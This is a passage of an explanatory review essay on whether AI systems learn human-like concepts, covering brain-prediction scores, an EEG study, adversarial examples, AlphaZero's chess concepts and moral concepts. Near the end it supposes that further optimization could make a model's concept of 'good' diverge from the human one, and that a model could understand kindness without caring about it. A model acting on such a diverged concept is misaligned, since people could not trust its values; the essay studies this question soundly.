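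Instruction tuning raised brain scores by an average of 6% across 25 models in one set of tests, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. Training on images or sound as well as text raised scores more reliably. For similarity judgments, however, Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from images, although they tested few models trained on them. Brain scores and similarity judgments probably measure somewhat different things.

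### Brain waves during a television comedy

In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) used EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, while six people watched three hours of *The Big Bang Theory*. The researchers fed the recordings to 14 EEG-trained networks from five families, and gave vision and language models the matching scenes and captions. They judged each EEG network by how well its representations predicted basic properties of the signal, such as its power in different frequency bands.

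Neighbouring moments of a programme are alike, so two smooth recordings can appear to match by chance. To correct for this, the researchers slid one recording along the other and measured how much agreement remained. The shift misaligned the scenes but kept each recording smooth.

Better EEG networks agreed more with EEG networks from other families, as measured by both nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA. They also had higher CKA with language models, but not consistently with vision models, and nearest-neighbour overlap with either kind of model showed no consistent trend. This is almost the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for vision and language, where the trend in nearest neighbours survived correction better than the trend in CKA. Waehner and colleagues suggest that low-level sensory signals may dominate the nearest neighbours in EEG, but they did not test this.

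The study used six viewers and one programme, so it can't show much. The overlap with vision and language was only slightly above the time-shifted control. The study also compares models with other models, and what an EEG network learns from scalp recordings may leave out most of what a viewer is thinking.

### What brain scores miss

The trend is less encouraging for vision. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes four gaps between vision networks and the brain. The most obvious is that networks predict only about half of the variation in the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, and that figure has barely moved in ten years. Among networks that classify more than about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the more accurate ones tend to predict these neurons worse. More training data continues to make networks' behaviour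 more human-like, but their match with neurons levels off.

Another is the geometry gap, which concerns what networks represent and brains apparently don't. A brain score measures only how well a network predicts a brain. If a brain tracked shape and colour, and a network tracked shape, colour and many other things, the network could still predict the brain perfectly. Muzellec and Kar therefore reversed the test and tried to predict the network's units from recorded neurons. According to InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, they used 1,320 images of ten familiar objects, such as bears, chairs and cars, plus 300 in other styles, including line drawings. The neurons predicted the networks much less well than the networks predicted the neurons. There was no such asymmetry between one brain and another.

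Recordings cover only a small sample of neurons, so some of the missing features could be in cells that nobody recorded. But comparisons between two brains have the same limitation, so it is less likely to explain the whole difference.

Mineault reconciles this with the finding that networks and brains share a small set of dimensions. The shared dimensions carry much of the variation, and common similarity measures give them the most weight. Networks can have many further dimensions that each carry little variation and barely affect the similarity score. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions better predict monkey neurons and human judgments, which is consistent with this explanation because their result concerns the shared dimensions.

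Harder tests also separate models that perform equally well on ordinary ones. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used them to design images meant to make monkeys' neurons fire at chosen levels. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, Kar (2026) disrupted the appearance of moving objects but preserved their motion. People and monkey neurons handled this well, but most video-recognition networks did not. Networks that learn by predicting what happens next came closest to the brain, but none reproduced the brain's shift over time from responding to appearance to responding to motion.

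Neuroscientists disagree about what a perfect score on predicting brain activity would mean. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covers an exchange between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton about whether a model that predicts this activity also explains it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

### Tiny changes that fool a network

Adversarial examples are the clearest evidence that a network can give the same labels as people but use different concepts. These are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A classifier may label photographs of apples just as people do, then label one of them a toaster with high confidence after a change that people can barely see.

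The effect comes partly from adding up many small changes. Suppose a classifier's "toaster" score is a weighted sum of the 150,000 numbers in an image, and each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing every number by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the score adds 1.5 to it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.004. Photographs almost never contain the coordinated pattern, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

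*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) suggests that these patterns are more than noise in a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the new training set was full of errors, such as dogs labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained on it did far better than chance on normal, correctly labelled photographs. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about cats and dogs, and separate networks can learn them. They are shared and predictive, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, but people don't use them.

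Training can reduce the difference. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, discusses a method by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that gives a classifier several versions of each image at different resolutions and combines the results. Shrinking an image tends to remove faint patterns in the finest detail but keep larger features, such as an elephant's outline. Attacks on the resulting classifiers change images in ways that people can understand, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur.

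The post also claims that the method massively increases robustness, but that claim has not held up well. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues showed that the method had made good attacks harder to find, and that better attacks still fooled the classifiers most of the time. So training at several resolutions seems to make a network's concepts look more human, but they can still differ from human concepts in many ways. Muzellec and Kar found that recorded neurons predicted networks' activity better if the networks had trained on adversarial examples, which is a further hint that robustness and human likeness go together.

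Two learners can agree on every apple in a test set because they have the same concept, or because their different concepts overlap on the usual cases. Similarity scores and odd-one-out tests mostly use the usual cases. Even among those, Studdiford and colleagues found that agreement was highest for objects that were typical of their category. Overlap on the usual cases may be enough for a photo-sorting program. It is much less reassuring if a capable system searches for whatever scores highest on its concept, because the search can lead to the cases where the concepts differ.

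### Learning a machine's concepts from chess

People might still be able to learn concepts they do not already have, as implied by the claim that general learners can acquire all natural abstractions. Chess is a good test because AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether a weighted sum of AlphaZero's internal activity could predict quantities that chess players use, such as the balance of pieces or the safety of the king. It could for many of them. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, without human games, so shared data can't explain this agreement. That makes the result some of the best evidence that learners can arrive at human concepts independently. But people invented chess, and its rules gave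 AlphaZero the same board, pieces and goal that human players have. Learners in the real world aren't given such a short list of things that matter.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked by searching for directions in AlphaZero's activity that were associated with its choice of one plan over another. They kept those that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

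The result is encouraging but small. Each grandmaster saw only a few dozen puzzles, so the smallest gain could easily be luck, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help. The researchers had also discarded concepts that the second network couldn't learn, which may have removed the ones least like human concepts. The study shows that some of the world's best players can learn some of a machine's concepts, at least well enough to find better moves, but not that most people could or that every concept is learnable.

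*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that perceptual concepts such as "dog" will stay close to human ones as AI systems improve, because there may be no better way to tell what people call a dog than by the features people use. It predicts that theoretical concepts will diverge, since human physicists have replaced their own many times. Specialized concepts, such as "pawn", are useful only for a particular activity, and an advanced AI might invent many of them for activities that people have never considered. Adversarial examples suggest that even perceptual concepts are harder to match to human ones than the essay allows, but it seems plausible that they will stay closer than the other two kinds.

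### Moral concepts

"Good" and "fair" are harder cases than "dog". The collisions in a gas make energy worth tracking, but no comparable process determines the fair way to divide a meal.

The Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis compares shared concepts to the bodies of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which evolved separately into much the same shape because all three had to swim fast. That shape also depended on having a backbone. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with completely different bodies. The post argues that learners likewise form similar concepts when they have similar surroundings, senses, tasks and limits, and that the similarity can disappear when one of these changes. Any intelligent alien would probably discover arithmetic. Aliens of about human size might have concepts like "container" and "tool", but they would be much more likely to share "promise"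 or "money" if they had studied people.

This claim is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis, and most experiments on trained networks are consistent with both. One reader objected that the difference was unclear, because the most important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to nearly every learner. The objection is fair for physical concepts but less convincing for moral ones, where the relevant pressures are plausibly social. Another reader pointed out that human moral instincts look like adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. An intelligent species that lived like ants might have no close equivalent of human fairness.

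The opposing hope is that AI systems can learn human values without having evolved like people, because people are a large part of what they learn about. A language model has to predict what people praise, resent and apologize for. Human values might be the shortest good summary of this behaviour. If so, a sufficiently good model of people would contain them. The reader who doubted the distinction between the two hypotheses guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction in general, but could be one for a learner trying to predict humans.

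This is a reasonable argument that a capable model will represent human values somehow, but a weaker argument that it will have one clear concept of "good". For example, "what helps the patient", "what the patient would approve of" and "what most doctors would say" lead to the same answer in most medical conversations, so the data barely distinguish them. They lead to different answers when, for instance, a comforting lie would please the patient. People also disagree about morality, so an accurate model of people has to represent many moral views, and the prediction task doesn't select one of them as correct.

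There is little direct evidence on whether the shared concepts are human ones. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their tests with 213 emotion words and found mostly the same predictors of agreement, which suggests that their results are not limited to physical objects. But a learner could know that guilt is more like shame than like joy without knowing what someone should feel guilty about. Meek and colleagues trained language models on moral reasoning or on brain recordings, and neither kind of training consistently improved the models' predictions of brain activity.

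The post's example is Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model whose behaviour led some people to think that training had found a general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural in the strong sense, giving such systems more responsibility is safer than it looks. If it only overlaps with the human concept under familiar conditions, further optimization could make the two diverge, much as an attack can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. The post's author does not know which is true.

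### Having a concept and acting on it

Even a perfect concept of goodness would not make a system good. A skilled con artist has to understand honesty very well to know what an honest person would say and what would make a victim suspicious. Another reader of the post described the distinction in terms of instincts and concepts. People understand both selfishness and altruism, though they are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic. Their concepts determine how they sort behaviour into kinds, and their instincts help determine which kind they want to engage in.

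The same applies to a model that learns human values by predicting people. It has to predict cruel people as well as kind ones, so its concept of kindness is as useful for writing a villain's dialogue as a saint's. Learning to predict people well doesn't by itself make the model care about kindness.
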